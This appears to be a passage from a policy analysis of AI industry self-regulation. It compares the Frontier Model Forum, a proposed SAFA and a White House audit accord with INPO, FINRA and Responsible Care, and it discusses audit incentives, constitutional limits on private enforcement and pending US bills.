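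Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, pointed out that the accord carries no penalties for missing a date. The reported commitments also do not specify who qualifies as an auditor, whether a company may dismiss an auditor that criticises it, or whether anyone outside the company will see the findings. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Forum, did not sign. Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed but do not belong to the Forum, which now has to coordinate companies that have never met its conditions for admission.

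### How the bodies compare

| Body | Outside inspection | Sanctions | Public enforcer | Shared damage from one accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, at first | None required | None explicit | Environmental law, but not for the programme's codes | Strong after Bhopal |
| INPO | Teams that include other operators' engineers | Low ratings, dearer insurance | NRC, which can close a plant | Very strong, partly by law |
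| FINRA | Its own examiners | Fines, suspensions, bans | SEC, which also supervises FINRA | Moderate |
| Frontier Model Forum | None | None announced | None behind its guidance | Mixed |
| SAFA, as planned | Third-party tests and accredited auditors | None reported | None | Mixed |
| White House accord | Auditors whom each company hires | None | A task force, with no stated penalties | Mixed |

In theory, SAFA would improve on the Forum through inspection, and the accord might do so sooner. All three share Responsible Care's original weakness, which is that members can fall short without penalty.

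It is harder to judge whether shared damage gives AI companies enough reason to police one another. The break-ins of 2026 hurt the whole industry by making legislators in Washington and elsewhere much keener on strict laws. But nuclear operators in the 1980s mostly had regional monopolies, so a rival's accident brought them no new customers, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers. Suppose an accident at one developer leads to rules that cost each of its rivals 50, but also sends each of them customers worth 80. Each rival ends up 30 better off and has no financial reason to prevent the accident. If the rules cost each rival 100 instead, it loses 20 and does have a reason. AI companies probably won't watch one another as closely as nuclear operators do unless there is an accident much worse than Three Mile Island, or a law makes them pay for one another's accidents.

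The government also has some power over developers. It put export controls on two of Anthropic's models in 2026, and the order that Trump eventually signed has given it considerable influence over releases. Perhaps Clayton's task force could play the role that the NRC played at Peach Bottom. For that to work, the government would have to treat companies more favorably if they keep the accord. If officials would block a model 20% of the time whether or not its developer had hired an auditor, developers would have no reason to hire a good one. They would have a reason if the rate were 5% for companies with credible audits and 40% for the rest. The White House has published nothing that ties its treatment of companies to whether they keep the accord.

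### What advocates and critics conclude

One argument for a FINRA for AI is that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks of highly capable models or judging whether developers' safeguards are adequate. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas makes this argument in a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). An industry body can match developers' salaries, borrow their engineers and change its rules in weeks. INPO's record supports the argument, since its teams knew a great deal about badly run nuclear plants before the regulator acted.

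Critics reply that the industry's expertise justifies giving it some role in regulation, but not sole responsibility. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, draws on the history of financial crises in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026) to argue that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. In the report that 李 relayed, a person who had worked with the Forum said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about a danger by founding a new organisation, which may not solve anything.

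The older evidence favors Steele's position. INPO and FINRA, the two successes, were both backed by a public agency, and Short and Toffel found the same pattern across a much larger group of plants. Hassabis's original proposal, the advocates' best case, also included public backing. So the two sides disagree less about the ideal than about whether a private body is worth having until it has that backing.

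American constitutional law also limits a purely private body's power to enforce rules. Courts generally allow a private organisation to help enforce federal law only if a government agency supervises it. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A SAFA without government oversight could therefore never have FINRA's compulsory powers, and antitrust law makes it risky for rivals to punish one another without those powers. Sponsors who want a SAFA to enforce its rules would probably have to accept government oversight.

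Congress might still create a public enforcer. By early December there were three serious bills to set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Two of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent organisations to assess models, so a body like SAFA could work under the regulator. The third, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let CAISI limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim thought it the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

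Tam notes in *United States* that Illinois's compulsory audits do not begin until 2028 either. So for at least the next year, the closest thing to outside inspection of most American frontier models will probably be the audits that six companies commission under the accord. The White House could make these audits more useful without waiting for Congress by asking each company to let its auditor send the findings straight to CAISI.
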